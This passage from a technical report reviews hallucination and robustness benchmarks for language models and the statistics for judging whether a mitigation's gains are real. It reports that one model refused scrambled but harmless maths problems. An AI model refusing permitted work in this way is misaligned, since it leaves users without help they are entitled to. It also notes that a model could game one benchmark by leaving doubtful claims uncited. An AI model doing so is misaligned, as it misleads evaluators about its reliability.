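These figures imply that Carbon got about 59% of questions right and 5% wrong, while Fable 5.1 got 68% right and 22% wrong. Fable 5.1 is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. The net score puts Carbon first because its penalty of 1 weights right and wrong answers equally. Someone with a good way to catch errors might reasonably prefer Fable 5.1.

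Artificial Analysis handles this trade-off differently in its overall ranking of models, which gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. A model that declined every question would get the full 5% for not hallucinating and none of the 10% for accuracy, or a third of the marks available for factual knowledge.

### Long answers

A paragraph may contain twenty facts, some right and some wrong, so grading the whole answer as right or wrong loses most of the information. FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits an answer into atomic claims, each stating one fact, and reports the share that a reference source supports. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and won three Nobel Prizes" contains two claims, and only the first is true, so it scores 50%. The original experiments scored biographies against Wikipedia.

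In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues published SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) along with a question set called LongFact. SAFE checks claims against Google results instead of Wikipedia. As Fan and colleagues describe it, a language model first turns the answer into claims that make sense on their own. For each claim, it writes a search query, reads the resulting snippets, and uses them to write another query. After five rounds, it decides whether the results support the claim.

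The share of supported claims is called precision, and a model can raise it by saying less. Wei and colleagues therefore combined precision with a measure of how much the answer contains. If S is the number of supported claims and N the number of unsupported ones, then

precision P = S / (S + N)

recall R = min(S/K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

and F1@K is 0 if S is 0. K is the number of supported claims at which an answer counts as complete, and the evaluator has to choose it. The invented answers below show how much depends on that choice.

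| Answer | True claims | False claims | Precision | F1@20 | F1@3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 3 | 0 | 100% | 26% | 100% |
| Medium | 16 | 4 | 80% | 80% | 89% |
| Long | 28 | 12 | 70% | 82% | 82% |

The short answer has the highest precision. A method that cut the medium answer down to the short one could be credited with reducing hallucinated claims from 20% to zero, even though it would also have deleted 13 true statements. F1@20 penalizes this loss, because the short answer has only 3 of the 20 true claims expected.

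But F1@20 also ranks the long answer slightly above the medium one, even though the long answer has three times as many false claims. At K = 3, the order reverses completely. Choosing K is therefore a value judgement, like setting the penalty for wrong answers, about how much error a reader should accept in exchange for more content. Papers that report F1@K should also give at least precision and the average number of claims.

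R measures recall only loosely, because it compares the number of true claims with K instead of checking the answer against a list of facts it should contain. An answer with twenty true but trivial claims about a drug would get full recall even if it omitted the drug's most dangerous side effect. Checking claims one at a time also misses answers that mislead by selection or emphasis.

LongFact has become too easy. Fan and colleagues note that models in the GPT-5 family have hallucination rates of around 1% on it even without web access, partly because the questions concern well-documented topics. They also criticize SAFE for using only search snippets. SAFE can reject a true technical claim when the evidence is in a table or footnote that the snippets leave out, and it can accept a false claim when a snippet is ambiguous.

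### Answers from documents, searches and images

Google DeepMind's FACTS suite tests several of these abilities separately. The Parametric part uses trivia questions that a model must answer from memory, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. The Search part gives every model the same web search tool, and many of its questions require finding several facts in sequence. One asks for the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers, whom the model must first identify. The Grounding part tests whether an answer follows from a supplied text, and the Multimodal part uses questions about images.

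The overall FACTS score is the average accuracy on the four parts. Each part has a public question set and a private one held by Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions. The table shows results from December 2025. The first four rows come from *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), the technical report on the suite. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*.

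| Model | Grounding | Multimodal | Parametric | Search | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 46.1% | 76.4% | 83.8% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 46.9% | 63.2% | 63.9% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 44.1% | 55.8% | 77.7% | 61.8% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | 25.7% | 58.6% | 75.3% | 53.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 39.2% | 30.6% | 73.2% | 51.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro's average score was nearly 7 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but it was less faithful to supplied texts. It gained 13 points from memory and 20 with search, but lost 5 on Grounding. That loss is larger than the margins of error, which are about 2 points on each score. A company that wanted a model to summarize contracts would have had some reason to keep the older one.

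Models from different laboratories also lead different parts. In March 2026, the newsletter The Aggregate Digest reported that GPT-5.2 led on Grounding with 76.2%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led on Search with 85.6% and on Parametric with 78.9%.

Vectara, a company that sells search and retrieval software, runs an older leaderboard that measures faithfulness. Each model summarizes supplied documents, and a trained classifier called HHEM judges whether each summary is consistent with its document. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries judged inconsistent. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports rates from the July 2026 update of 7% for GPT-5.4, 5% for an unspecified Mistral model and 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

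Those figures are secondhand and need some caution. Voss's headline gives Gemini 4 Carbon a hallucination rate of 4.2% on AA-Omniscience. A few days earlier, Artificial Analysis listed 11% for that model and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, so Voss may have confused the two.

Summarization is a narrow test. A summary that only copies one sentence from the document is perfectly faithful. Hallucination rates are also low partly because the document contains all the information the model needs, so a 3% rate here doesn't suggest a 3% rate on questions asked without a document.

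A newer test, Harvey LAB-AA, is meant to reward both faithfulness and completeness. Artificial Analysis runs it with the legal AI company Harvey, and it consists of 120 private legal tasks. A model reads the case documents and writes a document such as a memo or a contract revision. Three models then grade the work against a list of criteria, typically around 55. Version 1.1 added a separate check for statements that contradict the case documents or have no basis in them. A single material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero.

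This removes the incentive to say little, because a short memo would fail the criteria. It also treats a legal document with one serious fabrication as worthless, which is harsh but perhaps close to how a client would see it. But the hallucination check doesn't cover citations to case law, and invented cases are the best-known way that lawyers get into trouble when using language models.

### Conversations with citations

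HalluHard, Fan and colleagues' benchmark, covers citations and follow-up questions. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, scientific research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each of the first two replies, another language model plays the user and writes a natural follow-up, so each conversation has three turns. The tested model must cite a source for its factual claims, except in the programming conversations.

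The grader extracts claims from the replies and looks for the cited sources, reading full web pages and PDFs where it can. It then checks each claim for a reference failure, where the cited source doesn't exist or the model got its details wrong, and a content failure, where the source doesn't support the claim. Either one makes the claim a hallucination. In one content failure, a model correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but claimed that its questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, whereas the paper requires answers that don't change over time.

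Of the mitigations, Fan and colleagues tested web search most directly, by running two models with and without it. The rates below are percentages of checked claims, except for programming, where they are percentages of replies with at least one invented package, import or function call. Each cell gives the rate without search, then the rate with it.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2-thinking |
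| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal | 44.8 → 33.0 | 33.5 → 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 → 29.6 | 75.3 → 52.6 |
| Medical | 85.6 → 29.2 | 74.0 → 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 → 29.0 | 32.2 → 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 → 30.2 | 53.8 → 38.2 |

Web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate across the four subjects. Almost all of the improvement came from research and medicine, and the rate rose slightly in programming, the only subject that didn't improve. Web search also lowered GPT-5.2-thinking's average and halved its programming rate, but it didn't help with legal questions, the one exception for that model.

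Fan and colleagues also report the two kinds of failure separately for research questions. With search, Claude Opus 4.5's reference failures fell from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims, and its content failures fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. GPT-5.2-thinking's reference failures fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but its content failures fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Search mostly solved the problem of invented papers, but the models still cited real papers that didn't support their claims. Those errors are harder for a reader to notice because the link works and the paper exists.

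Part of the gap between the two models may come from what they cite. Claude cited more encyclopedic pages and GPT more research papers, which are often PDFs that the models couldn't open from a link. Claude's lower rate might reflect easier sources as well as more careful reading. A researcher who wants to read the original paper may not consider those easier sources an advantage.

More reasoning had a less consistent effect. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 had a hallucination rate of 46.4% with reasoning turned off, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting tested. Averaged over all subjects, DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better (76.8%) than its ordinary one (75.8%). Fan and colleagues observe that models cite more sources and make more claims when they reason more, which creates more chances for error. That could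 offset some of the benefit, but the rate per claim should rise only if the additional claims are also more likely to be wrong than the rest.

In the subjects that require citations, hallucination rates generally rose over the three turns. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared in later turns, which suggests that models build on their own mistakes. A single-question benchmark can't detect this. In programming, the rate fell over the conversation, probably because follow-ups tended to narrow the task from building something to fixing one function.

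HalluHard has weaknesses as a test of mitigation methods. The follow-up questions depend on the model's earlier replies, so the baseline and the modified system answer the same question only in the first turn. A true statement with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination, so the hallucination rate measures faithfulness to cited sources more than factuality. The grader also seems to extract only claims that come with a reference, so a model could lower its rate by leaving its least reliable claims uncited.

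Models can also still gain by saying less. Fan and colleagues check up to five random claims per reply and argue that this prevents the problem. The sampling gives long and short replies similar weight, but five random claims from a reply have, on average, the same precision as the whole reply, so a model that made only a few safe claims would still get an excellent score. Reporting the number of claims, as they do for the reasoning comparison, is a better safeguard.

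In a smaller experiment, the team asked models 350 short questions, some about obscure but real artworks and papers and others about invented ones. Models declined to answer far more often when the item didn't exist, and did worse on the obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that real items appear just enough in the training data to make models likely to guess. If so, a test that uses only invented names will overstate how well a method prevents hallucination on real but rare topics.

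### Why rankings disagree

Two tests can rank the same models differently even when every question and grade is correct. The baseline results from the self-check experiment show this on one set of questions, SimpleQA, where Gemini 3 Pro declined about 1% of the questions and Claude Opus 4.5 about 33%.

| Measure | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 71% | 37% |
| Wrong answers per question | 28% | 30% |
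| Wrong answers per non-correct reply | about 97% | about 48% |

Gemini answers many more questions correctly, and Claude is much better at declining when it doesn't have the correct answer. They give almost the same number of wrong answers. Gemini would rank far ahead of Claude on accuracy but far behind it on AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate.

Giving models tools can change their ranking again. Claude Opus 4.5 has by far the lowest Parametric score of the five models in the FACTS table, but its Search score is within five points of GPT-5's. With web search, it also had the lowest average hallucination rate of any system on HalluHard. When a model can look up obscure facts, its factual accuracy depends less on remembering them and more on reading sources correctly.

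Gemini 2.5 Flash also performed differently from memory than from a supplied text. It had the lowest of the three Vectara hallucination rates that Voss quotes, but Jackson and colleagues singled out its September 2025 version for a high hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience. Results on AA-Omniscience depend heavily on whether a model recognizes what it doesn't know, which summarizing a supplied document doesn't require.

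The best test for a mitigation method depends on what the method is supposed to change, and it should be paired with a second test that could reveal the likely side effect. For abstention training, AA-Omniscience's net score could be paired with accuracy under Epoch's guessing prompt, which would show whether the model had lost knowledge or only become more cautious. For retrieval, HalluHard's split between reference and content failures is more informative than another point on SimpleQA.

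## Experiments that reword or alter the question

People can ask the same question in many ways, but a fixed question set usually tests only one of them. A mitigation method could raise the score on that wording without improving answers to the others. Perturbation experiments test for this by making a controlled change (a perturbation) to each question and running the model again. How to interpret the result depends on what the change preserves.

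| What changes | Example | What should stay the same | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wording | A paraphrase | The facts and what is being asked | Unchanged |
| Formatting | Typos, extra spaces, stray quotation marks | The facts and what is being asked | Unchanged |
| Option order | The right option moves from A to C | The set of options | Same option, new letter |
| Numbers | 48 clips become 30 clips | The steps of the solution | Recomputed |
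| Irrelevant additions | A remark about the size of some fruit | The relevant facts and the steps | Unchanged |
| Reasoning so far | A half-finished solution with a wrong sum in it | The question | Unchanged |

The usual measure is the mean drop, which is accuracy on the original questions minus average accuracy on the variants. The worst-case drop uses the lowest-scoring variant instead of the average. A stricter measure is the share of questions the model gets right under every variant. In the invented example below, a model answers four questions, each in four wordings.

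| Question | Original | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Variant 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| 2 | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| 3 | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The mean drop and the worst-case drop are both zero, but the system misses every question under at least one variant. A system that always got questions 1 and 2 right and always missed the others would match its accuracy in every column, but would get half of the questions right under all variants.

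A smaller drop in accuracy from the original questions to the variants isn't always an improvement. Suppose a mitigation method lowers accuracy on the original questions from 90% to 80% and leaves accuracy on the variants at 72%. The drop shrinks from 18 points to 8, even though the method didn't improve accuracy on either set. Papers should therefore report both accuracies, with and without the method.

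### Changing the numbers

The best-known experiment of this kind, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), is now mostly of historical interest. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 variants of the 100-question set, and tested 25 models. For 21 of the models, accuracy on the original questions was above the middle of the range for the variants. Changing the numbers affected accuracy more than changing the names, which made little difference. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original questions had leaked into the training data, and that models were matching patterns instead of reasoning.

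The drop in 21 of the 25 models is weak evidence because every model answered the same 100 original questions. If these happened to be slightly easier than their variants, nearly all the models would show a drop. The variation among the 50 sets is weak evidence too. Gemma2-9B's scores on its best and worst sets differed by more than 12 points, but a model with an independent 80% chance of getting each question right would show a gap of about 18 points by luck.

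Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found that the variants were harder in one respect, because they contained larger numbers. They retested 20 of the open models with an analysis that allowed for some templates being harder than others, and only eight showed a statistically significant change. They measured each question's numerical load by adding the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers. A question containing 5 and 20 has a load of 2, and one containing 50 and 200 has a load of 4. After they adjusted for this load, the change remained significant for only about four models.

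They also changed the worked examples in the prompt for the eight affected models. Two versions reworded the solutions, and two asked for Python code so that a computer did the arithmetic. For five of the eight models, the drop was no longer significant under any of the four versions. A general failure to reason is therefore an unlikely explanation for those five. The cause is still unclear, because the code prompts changed both the answer format and how the arithmetic was done. The five models may also still have had a drop, since an analysis with only 100 original questions could easily miss a drop of two or three points.

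In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid large numbers from the start. Their program uses a language model to convert a problem into a formula, choose new values and edit the text. It then computes the new answer from the formula. In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, so the answer is 48 + 48/2 = 72. In the altered version, she sells clips to 30 friends and then a fifth as many, so the answer is 30 + 30/5 = 36.

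Barker and colleagues started with questions that GPT-OSS (120B) had answered correctly. On the altered GSM8K questions, GPT-OSS scored 87.8%, DeepSeek-R1 (70B) 80.6% and Gemma4 (31B) 74.2%, which they report as drops of 12, 19 and 26 points.

Those drops are overstated for two of the models, because they assume every model originally scored 100%. Gemma4 got 1,627 of the 2,000 original questions right, so it can't have got more than 86% of the 1,885 source questions right. If the 732 questions that passed the validity checks were typical of the source questions, its drop was at most about 12 points, and DeepSeek-R1's was at most about 7. If those 732 questions were easier than average, the drops could be somewhat larger.

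On MAWPS, a set of simpler word problems, Gemma4 scored 98.3% on the altered questions and 94.5% on the full original set, but the study records a drop of 1.7 points because it uses 100% as the baseline. That baseline may be too high even for GPT-OSS, which could have got some of its original answers right by luck. Asking all three models the unaltered versions of the surviving questions again would fix both problems.

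Two other experiments by Mirzadeh and colleagues changed more than the numbers. Accuracy fell when they added conditions to a question, such as a second price change and a discount on a phone call. The added conditions make the task harder, so the drop isn't evidence of poor robustness.

GSM-Symbolic's tests with irrelevant details are better evidence. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. The irrelevant detail is that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Adding such details lowered accuracy by up to 65% across the models tested.

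Irrelevant remarks may mislead models because every detail in a school problem normally matters. To test this, Mirzadeh and colleagues gave two models eight worked examples whose solutions ignored an irrelevant remark. Llama 3 8B did no better, and a Phi-3 model did slightly worse. This suggests that the expectation explains little of the problem in those two models, but both are small and old.

### Scrambled text and refusals

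In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) applied 13 reversible changes to the text of problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a US high-school mathematics competition, without altering the numbers or the mathematics. Some changes are mild, like inserting "not not" before a number. Others reverse every word, interleave two problems letter by letter, or write the text up and down the columns of a grid. When a change needed decoding, the researchers explained the rule in the prompt and told the model to recover the original problem before solving it.

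The strongest models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were largely resilient, with average accuracy drops of 3% and 8%. The five open models did much worse, with average drops of up to 54%. The layout of the text had a large effect on accuracy. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid and 65% when it ran up and down the columns. Qwen3-30B scored 16% and about 1% on the same two layouts.

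Claude Opus 4.6 had an average drop of 52%, about as bad as the weakest open models, but for a different reason, which was that it refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get around them. A refusal is a failure for someone who wants the problem solved, but it isn't faulty reasoning, so refusals need to be counted separately here too.

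Replies cut off at the limit of about 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) also counted as failures. When the text ran around the edge of a rectangle, Nemotron-7B scored 0% and used 27,000 tokens on average, so many of its replies were probably cut off. A higher limit would show whether it could answer correctly with more tokens.

For the open models, the main difficulty is telling bad reasoning from bad decoding of the scrambled text. In a separate experiment, Golikov and colleagues put several unscrambled problems in one prompt and scored only the last. Every open model they tested, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, became less accurate on the last problem as the number of earlier ones grew. Decoding can't explain this decline. Golikov and colleagues attribute it to interference from the model's own earlier reasoning, which might also contribute to the failures on scrambled text.

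This control doesn't measure how much of the original drop came from decoding. A more direct control would have the model write out each recovered problem, and would compare its accuracy on the correctly recovered problems with its accuracy on the same problems unscrambled. If the two were equal, errors in the model's mathematics would not explain the drop.

It is also unclear how much the scrambling matters in practice, because few people give a chatbot a math problem with its text arranged around the edge of a rectangle.

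### Typos, padding and paraphrases

Typos are much more common. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied small changes of this kind to eight existing benchmarks. The changes included typos and spacing errors, padding with spaces, quotation marks or line breaks, added material such as personas or emotional phrases, and paraphrases by GPT-4o. A language model checked samples of every type, and three experts also checked the riskiest types, such as deleting or merging words. They judged that 99.8% of the altered questions kept all the crucial information. The main comparison covers two commercial and six open models on the six multiple-choice benchmarks.

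The table gives the accuracy drop in percentage points for five of the models. Each figure is for the most harmful change in its group, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
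| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typos and spacing errors hurt every model, including the commercial ones. Paraphrasing did little harm except to GPT-5. The small effect on the other models may be because GPT-4o wrote paraphrases that were clearer than the originals. Rewordings by people could be harder.

These are worst cases, so a typical change lowers the score less. Taking the worst of several scores also exaggerates the drop, because some scores will be low by chance. GPT-5's results come from a setting with very little reasoning and may not apply to its normal use.

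A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Mitigation claims often rest on a gain of a few points under one prompt format. If a space or a quotation mark can reverse the order of two models, it might also reverse the order of a baseline and a modified system.

Romanou and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the prompt. They score each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong, then split the variance into two parts:

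V_item = variance between questions in the model's average score

V_prompt = variance between prompts for the same question, averaged over questions

brittleness = V_prompt / (V_item + V_prompt)

In the invented table above, the less steady system averages 0.5 on every question, so its V_item is 0, its V_prompt is 0.25 and its brittleness is 100%. The steadier system has a brittleness of 0%. Romanou and colleagues found a brittleness of about 50% for most of the open models and more than 25% for the commercial models. Both figures are upper bounds, because the researchers ran each prompt once and couldn't separate the effect of the prompt from ordinary variation between runs.

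Brittleness can be high even when few answers change. Suppose a model gets 98 of 100 questions right under every prompt and the other two right half the time. Its brittleness is about 50%, although its answers change on only 2% of questions. The share of questions that the model gets right under every variant is easier to interpret.

*Brittlebench* directly tests one method meant to improve reasoning. Romanou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step before answering, and compared this with answering directly. Reasoning corrected about 2.4 times as many answers as it made wrong, but the average accuracy lost to typos, missing words and extra spaces fell only from 2.8 points to 2.4. The method therefore improved accuracy much more clearly than robustness, a difference that the accuracy gain alone would not show.

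### Errors planted in the reasoning

Self-checking helps only if the model notices mistakes in its own draft. *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) tested something close to this with 13 models. Each model was given GSM8K problems with the first few steps of a solution and asked to finish them. The steps were either correct or contained a planted flaw. Each kind of flaw was tested on 100 problems.

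Wrong sums lowered average accuracy the most, from 96% to 78%. The largest drops were in small models, with Ministral 3B falling from 80% to 22% and Gemma 3 4B from 95% to 39%. Among larger models, GPT-5.2 fell from 99% to 92%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each gained one percentage point, which is well within chance on 100 problems.

In one problem, the partial solution contained the error 42 + 14 = 54, and GPT-4o-mini halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. In another, the error was 40 − 7 = 89. Gemini 3 Flash called this a typo, recalculated and got the right answer.

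Other flaws reduced accuracy less. When Aravindan and Kejriwal kept the correct sum and added that the problem's author believed a wrong one, accuracy fell by 3 points on average. Removing steps lowered it by 2 points, and adding irrelevant ones lowered it by less than 1. Changing the units partway through, for example from minutes to seconds, lowered accuracy by 9 points, but many questions didn't specify a unit for the answer, so some answers marked wrong may have been correct amounts in another unit.

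They measure robustness by dividing accuracy with the flaw by accuracy without it, which gives 0.275 for Ministral 3B. This ratio rises, and the drop in accuracy shrinks, even if a method's only effect is to make the model worse on clean problems.

The experiment probably overstates how well a model can check its own work. A planted error like 40 − 7 = 89 is obviously wrong, whereas a model's own mistakes usually look plausible. A fairer test of a self-checking method would mix wrong solutions the model had written with correct ones, then measure how many errors the method fixed and how many correct answers it made wrong.

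### Factual answers that depend on the prompt

A model's answers to factual questions can also change while its accuracy stays the same. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) calls this prompt multiplicity and measures it for 16 models on eight benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark, the paper shuffles the answer options, changes or reorders the worked examples in the prompt, or paraphrases the question.

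Let G(p, x) be the model's answer to question x under prompt p. Ganesh and colleagues define two quantities:

ambiguity = share of questions x for which G(p, x) ≠ G(p′, x) for at least one pair of prompts p and p′

self-consistency of x = 1 − Pr[G(p, x) ≠ G(p′, x)], for two prompts p and p′ picked at random

Self-consistency is calculated for each question, while ambiguity is calculated over a whole benchmark. Suppose a model answers a question under 20 prompts, giving one option 19 times and another once. The question counts toward ambiguity, but its self-consistency is about 0.9. With a split of 15 to 5, self-consistency is about 0.6. Ganesh and colleagues treat an answer as stable if self-consistency is at least 0.8, which requires at least 18 matching answers when there are 20 prompts and two competing options.

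On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama 2 13B Chat had an average accuracy of 34.8% across 20 orderings of the options, with a standard deviation of only 0.4 points. But its answer changed at least once on 60.5% of the questions. Llama 3 8B Instruct had nearly the same accuracy, 34.6%, but its answer changed on 31.0% of the questions. The two models would appear equally reliable on a benchmark that reported only accuracy.

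A self-check can expose unstable errors but not persistent ones. In one Med-HALT question about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease, Llama 3 8B Instruct chose tetracycline under every ordering, although the drug has known risks in pregnancy. The model's base version kept changing its answer.

The self-check that Kalai and colleagues tested should therefore work better on some benchmarks than on others. Most errors on TruthfulQA were persistent, as expected for questions about popular misconceptions, while unstable answers were much more common on Med-HALT.

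Ganesh and colleagues go further and conclude that common hallucination detectors detect consistency rather than correctness. They tested four detectors based on a model's own uncertainty. On TruthfulQA, all four gave significantly different average scores to stable and unstable answers, but none did so for right and wrong answers. On Med-HALT and Wiki-FACTOR, a benchmark built from Wikipedia, three of the four did separate right answers from wrong ones, so the conclusion seems too strong for those two benchmarks.

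Ambiguity also has the drawback that it can only rise as researchers try more prompts. If 2% of prompts lead a model to give a stray answer to a question, the chance of seeing at least one is about 18% with 10 prompts and 64% with 50. Ganesh and colleagues used 50 prompts for TruthfulQA, 20 for Med-HALT and 10 for Wiki-FACTOR, so the ambiguity figures for these benchmarks aren't comparable. Average self-consistency has no built-in tendency to rise or fall as prompts are added. Whichever measure researchers use, they should test a mitigation method by running the same prompts with and without it.

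The models are also old, ranging from GPT-J, released in 2021, to Llama 3, released in 2024. An accuracy of 35% on Med-HALT isn't far above the 20% to 25% that guessing would give with four or five options, so frequent changes of answer are unsurprising. The researchers also recorded the option to which each model assigned the highest probability, instead of having the model write an answer. Current models writing free text may behave quite differently, though measuring that would require a grader that can tell when two differently worded answers agree.

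### Retrieval can add instability

Retrieval should make a model's answers depend less on facts it learned only partially in training. Ganesh and colleagues tested this on Wiki-FACTOR and FEVER, two benchmarks based on Wikipedia. They made ten paraphrases of each question and ran a keyword search of Wikipedia with each paraphrase.

Retrieval increased the share of questions that the models consistently answered correctly. Among the remaining questions, however, the results shifted from persistent errors toward unstable answers. Ganesh and colleagues attribute this shift to different paraphrases retrieving different documents.

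In one Wiki-FACTOR item, Llama 3 8B Instruct without retrieval usually chose an answer in which a bar owner named Tarracino retired in 1992, when the correct year was 1989. With retrieval, only some paraphrases retrieved a document with the correct year, and self-consistency fell from 0.82 to 0.45. This drop accompanied an improvement, because the model had been reliably wrong and was now sometimes right. In another item, the model had usually been right about a boxing trainer's career, but it began to choose wrong answers when some paraphrases retrieved unrelated documents. Self-consistency fell by about the same amount, from 0.82 to 0.49, so a consistency score doesn't show whether retrieval helped or hurt. The difference is visible in the accuracy for each question, averaged over its paraphrases.

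The evidence that unstable retrieval causes unstable answers is stronger on Wiki-FACTOR than on FEVER. For Llama 3 8B Instruct on Wiki-FACTOR, the retrieved document changed with the paraphrase for 73% of the questions with unstable answers, compared with 27% of those the model consistently got right. On FEVER, the figures were 93% and 88%. Because retrieval was almost as unstable for the FEVER questions the model consistently got right, it can't be the whole reason that other answers changed.

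Ganesh and colleagues also didn't check whether the paraphrases kept their meaning, and a paraphrase that altered a question could change both the document and the answer. A useful control would reword the question while giving the model the same document each time. If the answers became stable, the search step would be the problem, and a search method that depends less on exact words might fix it. If they didn't, the instability would come from the model or the paraphrases.

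## Statistical tests of whether a gain is real

Mitigation methods often improve a benchmark score by only a few percentage points, which may be no more than chance would produce. Even a real gain may not appear on other datasets, or may be too small to matter in practice or to outweigh the method's drawbacks. Each possibility needs to be checked separately.

Most papers don't address whether their results could be due to chance. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a review of over 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to apply long-established statistical methods to language model evaluations.

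### Two tests of the same gain

Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger set that someone might have asked. A different sample would have given a slightly different score, and the standard error (SE) is the typical size of that variation. For an accuracy of p on n questions,

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Suppose a method raises accuracy on 1,000 questions from 72% to 74%. Each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points. If the two systems had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be

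√(1.4² + 1.4²) ≈ 2 points

Dividing the gain by its standard error gives z, which is about 1 here. The 95% confidence interval is the gain plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or −1.9 to +5.9 points. Over many repetitions of the experiment, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true gain.

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the method had no effect. A z of 1 gives a p-value of about 0.32, so a useless method would produce a difference at least this large almost a third of the time. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05. The probability that the method is useless is a different quantity, because it also depends on how plausible the method was to begin with.

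This analysis ignores the fact that both systems answered the same questions. If the sample happened to be easy, it was probably easy for both. A paired comparison uses the results on each question, which might look like this:

| | Modified system right | Modified system wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline right | 680 | 40 |
| Baseline wrong | 60 | 220 |

The systems disagree on 100 questions. If the method had no effect, these should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they are from an even split:

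z = (60 − 40)/√(60 + 40) = 2

The p-value is now about 0.05, and the interval for the gain is roughly 0 to 4 points. The accuracies haven't changed, but the evidence is much stronger because the analysis uses more of the data.

The result is still borderline. The exact McNemar test gives p = 0.057, while the mid-p version, which Arawjo recommends for small tests, gives p = 0.046. It would be silly to accept or reject a method because of that difference.

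Pairing helps less when the systems disagree more often. If they disagreed on 300 questions, split 160 to 140, the gain would still be 2 points but z would be only 1.2. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared over 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of a single model's score. If that held here, the systems in the example would disagree on about 20% of questions, and z would be 1.4.

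A baseline and its modified version share a model, so they may disagree on fewer questions than a typical pair of models, but readers can't tell from the two accuracies alone. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, recommend reporting both disagreement counts, meaning the number of questions each version alone answered correctly (here 60 and 40). They couldn't report these counts for their own experiments because they hadn't kept the results for individual questions.

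### The smallest gain a test can detect

Power is the probability that a test gives a significant result when the method has a real effect of a given size. If the true gain is 2 points, the paired test above has a power of about 52%, so nearly half of such studies would not get a significant result.

Zhuang and colleagues studied models compressed to use less memory, but their formula applies to any paired comparison. For a power of 80% at the usual 5% significance level,

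smallest detectable gain ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) × √(d/n)

where d is the share of questions on which the systems disagree.

| Questions | 10% disagreement | 20% disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 8.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 500 | 4.0 points | 5.6 points |
| 1,000 | 2.8 points | 4.0 points |
| 4,326 (SimpleQA) | 1.3 points | 1.9 points |

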